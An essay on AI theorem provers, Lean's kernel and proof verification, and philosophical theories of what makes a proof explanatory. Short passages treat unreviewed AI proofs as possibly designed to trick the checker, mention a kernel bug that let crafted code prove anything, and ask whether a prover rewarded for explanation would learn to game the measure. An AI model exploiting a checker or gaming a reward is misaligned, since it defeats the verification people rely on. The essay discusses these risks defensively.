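# AI provers, verified proofs and the problem of explanation

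## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves out

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, the theorem, from assumptions and results already proved. Mathematicians have nearly always written proofs in a mix of prose and formulas, and have relied on one another to catch mistakes. Since the late 1960s, some have also written formal proofs, in languages exact enough for a computer to check every step. An AI prover is an AI system that produces proofs, in prose or in one of these languages. By 2026, such systems were settling questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for generations.

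On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They added that they looked forward to the work that would help explain the proof's new ideas, though by then nobody needed that work to be sure the hypothesis was true.

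### Formal proofs and prose proofs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* defines a formal proof as a sequence of formulas in which each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. Axioms are the statements a system starts from. Under a typical rule, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". Such rules depend only on the form of the formulas, so a machine can apply them without any information about what the formulas mean.

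Prose proofs skip most of these steps. One example is the proof that a group has only one neutral element. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its members and obeys a few laws, and a neutral element leaves every member unchanged. Suppose that e₁ and e₂ are both neutral. Then e₁·e₂ equals e₁, because e₂ is neutral, and it also equals e₂, because e₁ is neutral, so e₁ = e₂. A student who knows the definition follows this at once. The encyclopedia cites an estimate by Yehuda Rav that the same argument takes about 30 lines when written out from the axioms of logic and group theory, with a function symbol in place of the multiplication sign.

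Most mathematicians believe that any correct prose proof could in principle be expanded like this. The French group that wrote under the name Nicolas Bourbaki thought the translation would be "no more than an exercise of patience", but for long proofs it took a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, as Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. AI has since taken over much of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

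### Lean, its kernel and its library

Both of those AI-written proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and most AI provers use it.

Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, 5 has the type "natural number". Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type its author gave it. A small core program called the kernel performs this check. According to the Lean manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". A proof term is the full expression that makes up a proof.

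Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. Users write tactics, which are commands that each generate a piece of the proof term. One tactic rewrites both sides of an equation until they match. Another, `decide`, settles a statement by computing whether it is true. The kernel checks the resulting proof term, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. The check also doesn't depend on who chose the tactics or how. An AI prover may reach its proof by trial and error or by badly flawed reasoning, but the kernel checks only the finished proof term.

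People writing proofs in Lean don't start from the axioms each time. They can build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which dates from 2017. By Hales's count, it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A proof that needs a standard inequality can cite it from there. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives this library of verified mathematics as his main reason for using Lean.

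A prose proof states what is true at each stage and leaves the small steps to the reader. A Lean proof built from tactics mostly lists commands, and a reader who wants to know what each one achieved usually has to run the file and look at what remains to be proved. Authors can add comments and give intermediate results helpful names, but the comments never reach the kernel, and the choice of names doesn't affect whether it accepts the proof.

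### What acceptance guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in Lean is a logical consequence of the axioms and definitions behind it. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (Farmer, 2026) defines a logical consequence of a set of sentences as a sentence that is true in every possible situation where they are all true. A proof system is sound if it proves only logical consequences.

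Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three axioms beyond the basic rules of the logic. One makes two statements equal when each implies the other, one is a version of the axiom of choice, and one governs the construction that treats related objects as equal. An author can also declare new axioms or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean records as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

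That guide also sorts proofs into honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which may be designed to trick the checker. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class, for which it recommends a tool called comparator. Comparator builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, exports the proof term, rechecks it with the kernel and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. The user must still trust that Lean's logic is sound and that the kernel implements it correctly.

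In July 2026, the developers of Lean's kernel fixed a bug that had let specially built code prove any statement (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). The standard protection against such bugs is to run the exported proof through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a further step, a checker with its own formal proof of correctness. He also reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

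The Riemann hypothesis proof went through all of this. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the independent checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. It is hard to think of a long prose proof that has been checked as thoroughly.

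### Whether the statement is the right one

People had to vet the statement, because the kernel can't check whether it matches what an author meant. Xena's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Kevin Buzzard's blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how a statement can go wrong with a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. In that version, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement is false, although it looks right and compiles, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile. A misstatement that made the theorem too easy would be worse, since a proof of it could compile and mean very little.

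An expert spots the missing condition in seconds. Other statements take far longer to read because they depend on concepts that Mathlib does not yet define. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of code just to state. In the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

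A mismatch between a paper and its Lean code can also be open. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. Lean has checked that corollary, so the proof of the conjecture itself still needs some other check.

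Someone can remedy all of these problems by reading the definitions, correcting the statement or formalising the missing part. But even when the kernel has accepted a proof of exactly the intended theorem, it does not follow that anyone understands the argument. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile them only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores. A mathematician can confirm that a proof of that size works by compiling it, without reading it.

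### Proving that and showing why

Farmer writes that formal proofs are excellent for certifying that something is true but often communicate poorly why it is true. This distinction goes back at least to Aristotle and does not depend on computers or on the length of the proof. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, illustrates it with a short example involving a calculator.

The digits 1 to 9 on a calculator form a square with 7, 8, 9 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 1, 2, 3 at the bottom. If you type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in order, and then again in reverse, you get a number divisible by 37. For example, the bottom row gives 123321, and the left-hand column, from the top down, gives 741147. There are 16 such numbers, because each of the eight lines can be typed in two directions.

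One proof checks each case, showing that 123321 is 37 × 3333, 741147 is 37 × 20031, and so on for the other fourteen numbers. It leaves no doubt that the claim is true, but most people will be at least as puzzled as they were at the start about why the number is 37 and what it has to do with a keypad.

Another proof begins from the fact that the three digits on any line are evenly spaced. Call them a, a + d and a + 2d, where d is negative if the digits go down. The six-digit number is then

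100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

Collecting the terms in a and the terms in d gives

111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d),

and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. So 37 divides the number whatever a and d are. For 741147, a is 7 and d is −3, and the formula gives 1221 × 607.

This proof shows that the keypad matters only because the digits along its lines are evenly spaced. Any other evenly spaced digits would also work. For example, the keys 1, 3 and 5 do not lie on a line, but 135531 is a multiple of 37 too. The proof also shows that 3 and 11 divide all the numbers, which checking each case for divisibility by 37 does not. Lange concludes that the algebraic proof explains the result and the check of 16 cases does not, on his theory because the algebra treats all the numbers alike. The algebra shows that the result is, in a phrase he takes from a mathematician, "no coincidence".

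An explanatory proof shows why its theorem is true, as well as that it is true. Mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems they have already proved, which suggests that they want more than certainty. Lange notes that the mathematician David Gale denied any difference between explanatory proofs and others, though Gale later changed his mind.

Lean accepts both proofs. The case-by-case proof is, if anything, easier to write, because a single use of `decide` can finish it once the 16 numbers are listed. The algebraic proof needs the values of a and d for each line of the keypad, and then a tactic to confirm the factorisation. The kernel returns the same result for both, so its output doesn't show which proof a reader would prefer.

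### How an AI prover learns

The proof checker's answer can also be the training signal for an AI prover. Early theorem-proving programs searched through possible steps by fixed rules, and the number of paths grew exponentially with the length of the proof (Ju and Dong, 2026, *AI for Mathematics*). Most current provers start from a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers.

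Developers set those numbers in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, including textbooks, research papers and computer code. At each point, a training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and changes the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After a great many such changes, the model can continue a text plausibly. Given a theorem, it produces something that resembles the proofs people write, which may or may not be correct.

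In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model no longer has a human text to match. It makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm changes the model's numbers so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more probable. For a prover that works in Lean, the reward can be 1 if Lean accepts its proof of the given statement and 0 if not. A reward that depends only on whether the proof is accepted as correct is called a correctness reward. No mathematician has to read the attempts to assign it, and the model cannot get it with an argument that merely sounds convincing.

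Under such a reward, both calculator proofs score 1. Ju and Dong want AI systems to go beyond formal correctness because they value the ideas and methods that other mathematicians can take from a proof, which this reward does not measure. Will a prover trained only on correctness therefore tend to produce proofs that do not explain? If so, can anyone measure how well a proof explains, and train a prover on that measure without the prover learning to game it?

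## Accounts that place explanation in the proof

Judging whether an AI prover's proofs explain their theorems requires knowing what makes any proof explanatory. On a proof-based account, a proof explains because of its own features, whoever reads it. Philosophers call such accounts "ontic" and contrast them with reader-based accounts, on which a proof explains because it gives some reader understanding. A correct proof-based account would be very useful for training AI provers. If a program could detect the features that make a proof explanatory, it could score proofs for explanation without a mathematician, much as Lean checks them for correctness.

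### Steiner's characterizing properties

The current debate began with a 1978 paper by the philosopher Mark Steiner. On his theory, which Hafner and Mancosu set out in detail in *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* (2005), an explanatory proof uses a characterizing property of something the theorem mentions, which is a property that singles it out within a family of similar things. The theorem must depend on the property, so that the proof fails if another member of the family is substituted. It must also be possible to vary the property, rework the proof while keeping its idea, and arrive at a related theorem. Steiner rejected the ideas that explanatory proofs are the more general ones, the ones readers can picture, or the ones that could have led someone to discover the theorem.

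Steiner's example is a proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Suppose a/b did. Squaring gives a² = 2b². Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order, and squaring a number doubles how often each prime occurs in it. So 2 occurs an even number of times in both a² and b², and therefore an odd number of times in 2b². This means a² cannot equal 2b², so there is no such fraction.

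The argument depends on the prime factorisation of 2, so changing the number can change the result. In 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, the prime 3 occurs once, and the same argument shows that √12 is irrational. In 36 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3, every prime occurs an even number of times, so there is no contradiction, and √36 is 6. The proof therefore shows which whole numbers have irrational square roots, namely those whose prime factorisation contains some prime an odd number of times. With small changes it also covers cube roots and higher roots.

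Many textbooks prove the theorem differently. They take a/b in lowest terms, so that a and b have no common factor. Again a² = 2b², so a² is even, and a must be even because odd numbers have odd squares. Writing a as 2c gives 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even too. But then a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts the assumption.

This proof is short and needs less background, but it doesn't adapt as well. With 12 in place of 2, it would need the step "if 12 divides a², then 12 divides a", which is false because 12 divides 36, the square of 6, but doesn't divide 6. The argument works if one uses the factor 3 instead, but finding that factor requires factorising 12. The proof also works for primes such as 3 and 5, but one must check for each prime that if it divides a², it also divides a. By Steiner's test the factorisation proof is more explanatory, but the difference looks like one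 of degree.

A program could carry out part of this test in Lean by replacing 2 with other numbers throughout a formal proof, recompiling it each time and recording which steps fail. But the full test also requires specifying which family of objects to draw on and deciding whether a repaired proof still uses the same idea. Steiner left the notion of a family undefined, and Weber and Verhoeven (*Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, 2002) describe several of his central concepts as vague.

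They nevertheless give a proof that clearly passes. The law of cosines holds in every triangle and relates the sides a, b and c to the angle γ between a and b:

c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos γ.

By the law of cosines, c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos γ, where γ is the angle opposite c. If γ is a right angle, cos γ is 0, which leaves Pythagoras's theorem. If γ is obtuse, cos γ is negative, so c² is greater than a² + b². The property of having a right angle is easy to vary, and the result changes with it. Yet Wilhelm's *Comparing Mathematical Explanations* (2021) uses this proof of Pythagoras's theorem as its opening example of one that explains less well than Euclid's.

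Weber and Verhoeven hold that explanation in Steiner's sense takes a pair of proofs rather than a single one. The pair explains a contrast, such as why c² equals a² + b² in right-angled triangles but exceeds it in obtuse ones. The two proofs must share their axioms, background theorems and rules of logic, and differ in the defining property they use. This would be easier to program than Steiner's original test, because it mostly involves comparing two lists of premises, but someone would still have to choose the contrast.

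### Counterexamples from analysis

Michael Resnik and David Kushner (1987) objected that some proofs seem to explain but fail Steiner's test. One is the standard proof of the intermediate value theorem, which says that if a continuous function on an interval of real numbers starts below zero and ends above it, it equals zero somewhere in between. They found it hard to see how anyone could understand this proof and still ask why the theorem is true. But changing the number system doesn't turn it into a proof of something else. The proof fails over the fractions alone, where x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2 but never equals zero.

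Hafner and Mancosu were not satisfied with this objection, because it relies on two philosophers' sense of which proofs explain. They looked for a case in which a working mathematician had set out to explain a result that others found puzzling. They found one in a test that Ernst Kummer published in 1835 for whether an infinite sum of positive numbers a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … converges, meaning that its running total approaches a finite limit. Take a sequence of positive numbers B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. The sum converges if

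Bₙ · aₙ/aₙ₊₁ − Bₙ₊₁

approaches a limit greater than zero. An older test has the same form, but there the numbers 1/Bₙ have to form a sum already known to converge. In Kummer's test any positive numbers will do.

Otto Stolz gave a very simple proof of Kummer's test in 1885. From some point on, Kummer's condition makes each term aₙ₊₁ at most a fixed multiple of Bₙaₙ − Bₙ₊₁aₙ₊₁. When these differences are added, nearly everything cancels and the total stays finite. Alfred Pringsheim agreed in 1916 that this proved the test, but thought it left the freedom to choose the B's unexplained. His own proof distinguishes two cases. If the numbers 1/Bₙ have a finite sum, the older test applies directly. If they don't, he rewrites the condition with a different sequence whose reciprocals do have a finite sum, and the older test applies again. The B's can be arbitrary because a suitable sequence is always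 available, and Pringsheim wrote that this gave "the true reason why".

Steiner's theory cannot account for this proof, because the fact to be explained is that the sequence is arbitrary, and no property singles out an arbitrary sequence. Pringsheim uses the property that the sum of the numbers 1/Bₙ is either finite or infinite, but every positive sequence has this property, just as every whole number is even or odd.

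This is better evidence than Resnik and Kushner offered, but Pringsheim was judging his own proof. Hafner and Mancosu also quote the mathematician Konrad Knopp, who wrote that Stolz's proof was the first to make Kummer's test "fully intelligible". Two experts on infinite series thus seem to have disagreed about which proof brought understanding, which is a difficulty for any theory that relies on mathematicians' verdicts as data.

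### Kitcher's unification

Besides giving a new proof, Pringsheim constructed a companion to Kummer's test, which had seemed isolated from other convergence tests, and fitted both into a reorganised theory. In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* (2020), D'Alessandro uses the name "proof chauvinism" for the view that all or most mathematical explanation essentially involves explanatory proofs, and attributes it to Steiner.

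Philip Kitcher's theory (1989) starts from all the statements that a scientific community accepts. There are many ways to derive some of these statements from others, and each way uses a certain set of argument patterns. The best way derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, which means that they place tight limits on the arguments that fit them. Otherwise a single pattern such as "A, therefore A" would be enough, since it yields every statement. Kitcher calls the best set of derivations the explanatory store, and on his theory an argument is explanatory if it belongs to the store.

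The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) lists Kitcher's unification account among the reader-based theories, because he thought that science produces understanding through unification. But his criterion refers only to statements and derivations, so one could apply it without knowing anything about a reader. The encyclopedia also notes that he did not design it to judge whether an individual proof is explanatory.

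Lange objects that brute-force methods would count as too explanatory on Kitcher's account. One can prove a huge number of geometry theorems with the same few patterns by putting figures on coordinate axes and doing the algebra. For example, if the left and right halves of a trapezoid are mirror images, two lines drawn across it that are mirror images of each other have equal length. One can prove this with coordinates, but folding the figure down the middle shows why it is true. Lange adds that a new method can explain old theorems without proving any new ones, and it is hard to see how such a method would belong in Kitcher's store.

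Hafner and Mancosu made a related objection in 2008, using real closed fields, which are number systems that share the basic algebraic laws of the real numbers. Mathematicians can prove a theorem about all of these fields by proving it for the real numbers and then applying a general result that transfers it to the rest. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in his 1979 book because, outside the real numbers, they "do not explain". Hafner and Mancosu compared three methods of proof in this area and found that the ranking given by Kitcher's theory differed from mathematicians' own.

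To apply the theory to Lean, a program could treat Mathlib as the body of accepted statements. It would have to sort all the library's proofs into patterns, measure how stringent each pattern is, and search for a smaller set of patterns that yields the same statements. It could not search every possible set, so the result would be an approximation. The result would also depend heavily on how the program measured stringency, because the tactic `decide` proves many unrelated statements and could be mistaken for a very powerful pattern. Since a proof's score would depend on everything else in the library, it could change whenever somebody added a theorem.

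### Lange's salient features

Lange thinks people can often tell whether a proof explains its theorem by examining that proof alone. On the account he developed from 2014 to 2017, the question "why is this true?" gets its meaning from a striking feature of the theorem, usually a symmetry, a surprising simplicity, or a property shared by many different cases. A proof explains the theorem if it derives the result from a feature of the same kind in the problem's set-up.

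The striking feature of the calculator numbers is that 37 divides them all, and the algebraic proof traces this to another feature they share, their evenly spaced digits.

Lange's main example of symmetry comes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A computer generates a random number p between 0 and 1. Someone then flips a coin that lands heads with probability p 2,000 times. The chance of getting exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2001, and so is the chance of any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. The result can be proved by writing the chance as an integral and simplifying it until almost everything cancels. Zeitz found that this proof did not really explain the answer.

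In his preferred proof, the computer also settles each flip, by generating another random number and counting the flip as heads if that number is below p. It has now generated 2,001 numbers in the same way, and the number of heads is how many of the later numbers are smaller than the first. If all 2,001 are listed in order of size, the first one generated is equally likely to be in any position, so every possible number of heads has the same chance. The proof shows that the symmetry in the theorem was already present in the set-up.

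This account implies that some theorems have no explanation beyond their proof. The integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4, and because nothing about this result stands out, Lange thinks it makes no sense to ask for a proof that explains it. The number e begins 2.718281828, and the repeated 1828 is striking, but no known way of calculating e has a matching feature, and mathematicians treat the repetition as a coincidence.

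A program could handle symmetry better than any other part of Lange's account. Menelaus's theorem gives an equation that holds when a line crosses the three sides of a triangle ABC, extended where necessary, and the equation is symmetric in A, B and C. A common proof adds a line through A, and Einstein complained that this proof "favors, for no reason, the vertex A". A program could find that fault by swapping the letters and checking whether the steps still match.

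Computing which features of a theorem are striking would be much harder. Lange accepts that this depends on the audience. If extraterrestrials noticed different features, different proofs would explain the theorem to them. He denies that this makes explanation a matter of taste, because once a feature is salient, whether a proof uses a matching feature is a fact about the proof. But someone would still have to specify for the program which features people notice.

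### Whether induction explains

The theories disagree most clearly about a formula that many students learn early:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

A proof by induction checks that the formula holds for 1, then shows that if it holds for any number n, it also holds for n + 1. For n = 1, both sides equal 1. If the formula holds for n, adding n + 1 to both sides makes the right side n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, as the formula requires for n + 1. So the formula holds for every positive whole number.

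The pairing proof writes the sum twice, once forwards and once backwards:

1 + 2 + … + n

n + (n − 1) + … + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns. Twice the sum is therefore n(n + 1).

Most philosophers who discuss the example, including Steiner, think the pairing proof explains better than the inductive one. That judgment is hard to derive from Steiner's theory, though. He thought inductive proofs usually can't be varied in the way he required, but Hafner and Mancosu varied this one by changing the starting number and the step size. For the sum of the even numbers up to e, they obtain e · e′/4, where e′ is the next even number. For example, 2 + 4 + 6 is 6 × 8/4, or 12. They did the same for odd numbers, multiples of three and other sequences.

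Steiner's other defence was that induction characterizes the set of natural numbers and the theorem doesn't mention that set. But one can reword the theorem to begin "for all x in the set of natural numbers" and keep the same proof, and rewording a theorem shouldn't make its proof explanatory. This problem would arise constantly in Lean, because a formal statement always records what type of number n is.

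In 2010 Lange argued that inductive proofs never explain. An ordinary induction starts at 1 and works up, but one can also start at 5 and work both up and down. Lange reasoned that if the first kind of proof explains, the second should too. In the first, the case of 1 helps to explain the general formula, which in turn explains the case of 5. In the second, the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1. Each case would then help to explain the other, and explanations should not be circular.

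The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies. Alan Baker denied that the two kinds of induction explain equally well. Miguel Hoeltje and colleagues rejected the assumption that a general statement explains its instances, and without that assumption there is no circularity. John Baldwin defended inductive proofs as explanatory.

Lange gives a milder argument in his 2016 paper. An inductive proof treats the first number separately and all the others alike, so it falls between a check of every case and a fully unified proof. He also shows that pairing doesn't guarantee an explanation. Suppose one pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. There are n/2 pairs if n is even, and (n − 1)/2 pairs with the middle number left over if n is odd. Both calculations give the same formula, seemingly by coincidence. Writing the sum twice avoids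 the two cases and shows what they have in common, which is that the numbers are evenly balanced around (n + 1)/2.

Not everyone agrees that inductive proofs explain less than other proofs. Wilhelm quotes James Robert Brown, who judged that induction probably explains this formula better than a picture does. A program also couldn't identify the more explanatory proof by checking for induction, because a formal version of the pairing proof uses it too. That proof needs the fact that reversing the order of a sum leaves its value unchanged, and proving this for sums of any length requires induction.

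### Grounds

Some philosophers hold that mathematical truths have an order of their own, in which some are the grounds, or reasons, for others, and that a proof explains its result if it follows that order. The idea goes back at least to the fifth century, when Proclus objected to Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Euclid had extended one of the triangle's sides and used the angle this formed outside the triangle. Proclus argued that the angles have that sum whether or not anyone extends the side, so the outside angle could be a sign of the result but not its cause.

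In the nineteenth century Bernard Bolzano developed a theory of ground and consequence, and tried to rebuild parts of analysis and geometry using only proofs that gave grounds. This project led to his proof of the intermediate value theorem, which Resnik and Kushner later used against Steiner. The proof relies on the analysis of numbers and functions and uses no geometry.

Anyone who wants to use this idea has to say how to recognise a ground. Francesca Poggiolesi proposes writing the proof in a logical system and checking whether the concepts become more complex from the assumptions to the theorem. Christopher Pincock counts a proof as explanatory when it uses more abstract kinds of objects than those the theorem is about. The two could easily disagree about a proof that uses abstract algebra to establish a simple fact about whole numbers.

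Poggiolesi's proposal looks easier to compute. A program might measure a concept's complexity by counting the other definitions it depends on in Mathlib. But those definitions are designed to suit a large library. Mathlib defines continuity for very general spaces and treats functions on the real numbers as a special case, whereas students usually learn the real case first. The order of definitions in a library probably doesn't match the order of reasons that Bolzano had in mind.

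### Ranking one proof above another

Most of these theories aim to separate proofs that explain from proofs that don't. A ranking is more useful for training an AI prover than a yes-or-no verdict, because the prover improves by learning which of its attempts were better. Wilhelm argues that philosophers should start with a ranking too, since mathematicians often call one explanation better or deeper than another.

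Wilhelm defines a relation, "at least as explanatory as", between proofs of the same theorem from the same premises. Every proof is at least as explanatory as itself. If proof p is at least as explanatory as q, and q is at least as explanatory as r, then p is at least as explanatory as r. Some pairs of proofs may have no ranking. He adds a rule that if q contains all of p plus some extra lines, then p is at least as explanatory as q. A reward that obeyed this rule would never give a prover a higher score for adding irrelevant material.

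Wilhelm proposes that the more explanatory proof better balances simplicity against structural depth. Simplicity depends on the number of lines in the formal proof, their length, and the number of non-logical symbols. Depth is how much a proof's steps reveal about the structures involved. For example, the fact that the digits of a calculator number are evenly spaced is deeper than the fact that 37 divides 123321.

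Wilhelm applies this to two versions of the factorisation proof for √2. One assumes that √2 is a fraction and reaches a contradiction. The other takes any two whole numbers p and q, shows that 2 occurs an even number of times in p² and an odd number of times in 2q², and concludes that p/q is not √2. He counts eight lines in the proof by contradiction and seven in the direct proof, so the direct proof is slightly simpler. He also thinks it is usually deeper, because each line is a true statement about the numbers, while a proof by contradiction works out the consequences of a false assumption.

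Wilhelm's measure of simplicity is hard to apply in Lean. He says that brute-force proofs are generally no simpler than others, because they contain long lists. But when `decide` proves the theorem about calculator numbers, the list of divisions appears in neither the tactics nor the proof term, because the kernel does the arithmetic while checking the proof. Judged by length alone, the case-by-case proof could easily count as simpler than the algebraic one. The algebraic proof would have to make up for this with greater depth, but Wilhelm doesn't define depth, so a program could compute a proof's simplicity but not its depth.

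The choice of premises also causes problems. Wilhelm assumes that a proof which merely cites its own conclusion as a premise explains nothing, and gives it a score of zero. Every proof of a theorem ends with the theorem, so if the theorem is itself an allowed premise, every proof contains that one-line proof. By the padding rule, none of them can score above zero. Wilhelm wants this result for axioms, because he thinks they have no explanation. But if a trainer allowed all of Mathlib as premises, every proof of a theorem already in Mathlib would score zero. The trainer would have to remove the theorem, and probably also any result from which it follows in a line or two.

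Wilhelm uses a number from 0 to 1 to represent how well a proof explains, and requires the numbers to be consistent with the ranking. The numbers also order pairs of proofs that the ranking does not compare, and he warns that this part of the order may be meaningless. A reward in reinforcement learning is also a single number, so it would push a prover towards one of two proofs even when neither explains better.

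### Whether proofs explain at all

All of this assumes an objective difference between explanatory proofs and others, which Resnik and Kushner denied. As Weber and Verhoeven report their view, every proof answers at least the question of why its theorem is true, and some proofs help to answer other why-questions too. Mark Zelcer (2013) went further and denied that mathematics contains explanations in the sense that science does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him in connection with the view that all explanations are of one kind, a view that can be strict enough to rule out mathematical explanations even in science.

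One reply is that mathematicians often explicitly offer explanations. Hafner and Mancosu collected examples from research papers, including one by Tal Kubo and Ravi Vakil about a sequence of whole numbers whose properties "cry out for explanation". These examples show that mathematicians want something more than a proof, but not that they all want the same thing. Hafner and Mancosu doubt that a single theory will cover every case.

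Lange concedes that nothing in mathematics causes anything else, so mathematical explanations can't work like causal ones. He thinks they get their direction from the fact that axioms come before theorems and the set-up of a problem comes before its result. He argues, against Resnik and Kushner, that a proof doesn't explain just because somebody wants it. Someone who asked for the case-by-case check of the calculator numbers would get the proof they wanted, but not an explanation.

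Wilhelm offers a compromise in which a proof counts as an explanation when its score passes a threshold that varies with context. Raising the threshold reduces the proofs that count from nearly all to a few. This may settle some disputes about the word "explanation", but it relies on an objective ranking of proofs, which Resnik and Kushner would not accept.

On their view, a proof is more explanatory the more why-questions it helps to answer, so someone could still measure how explanatory it is by listing the questions and counting those it helps to answer. But the questions would have to come from the proof's readers, and no program could work them out from the proof alone.

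## Accounts that place explanation in the reader's understanding

A theory like Steiner's lists features of a proof but does not explain how they help anyone understand why the theorem is true. In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that theories of explanation should not leave out understanding. Reader-based accounts use a reader's understanding as the test of whether a proof explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these accounts as responding directly to Friedman's argument.

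*Mathematical Explanation: A Contextual Approach* (Delarivière, Frans and Van Kerkhove, 2017) distinguishes the two kinds of account by whether "this proof explains the theorem" can be true for one person and false for another. On a proof-based account it can't, and a proof could explain its theorem even if nobody ever understood it. Reader-based accounts allow the answer to vary between people, and they imply that a proof nobody understands explains nothing. They therefore need to say what understanding is.

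### Understanding as a set of abilities

In 1908 the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each step obeys the rules. He answered that almost everyone also wants to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Lean's kernel checks only that each step obeys the rules.

Avigad, in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), proposes that understanding mathematics consists in having certain abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. For proofs, the abilities Avigad has listed over the years include filling in missing steps, answering challenges to the argument, picking out its key features, drawing analogies and proving related theorems. Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in mathematics*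 (2024), offer a narrower account, in which a reader understands a proof by reconstructing the plan behind it.

One of Avigad's examples begins with the ancient mathematician Diophantus, who noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 8² + 1². The same holds for any two sums of two squares. One proof consists of an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out both sides:

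(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Avigad thinks this leaves the result mysterious. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is a square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image, a − bi, gives a² + b², which is called the norm of a + bi. The sums of two squares are therefore exactly the norms. Since i and −i obey the same laws of arithmetic, swapping them throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct. The mirror image of a product is therefore the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. This means that if x and y are sums of two squares, so is xy.

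Readers of the second proof often have what Avigad calls an "aha moment", but he judges their understanding by what they can do afterwards. For example, they can replace i with a square root of −2. The norms are then the numbers of the form a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two such numbers also has that form. For instance, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4². Someone who had only checked the original identity would have to find a new one for this case.

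Steiner's favoured proof that √2 is irrational can be adapted to other numbers, and he treated this as a fact about the proof itself. On an ability account, it matters only if readers can do the adapting. They should be able to work out whether √12 is irrational, say which step fails for √36, and point to where the argument uses the fact that each number has only one prime factorisation. The textbook proof, which uses a fraction in lowest terms, gives readers fewer of these abilities, though they can still repeat the argument for √3.

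### What the reader knows and wants

Delarivière and colleagues build on Avigad's idea. On their contextual account, a proof explains a theorem to someone if it gives that person abilities appropriate to understanding why the theorem is true. Whether it does so depends on the person's knowledge, skills and aims.

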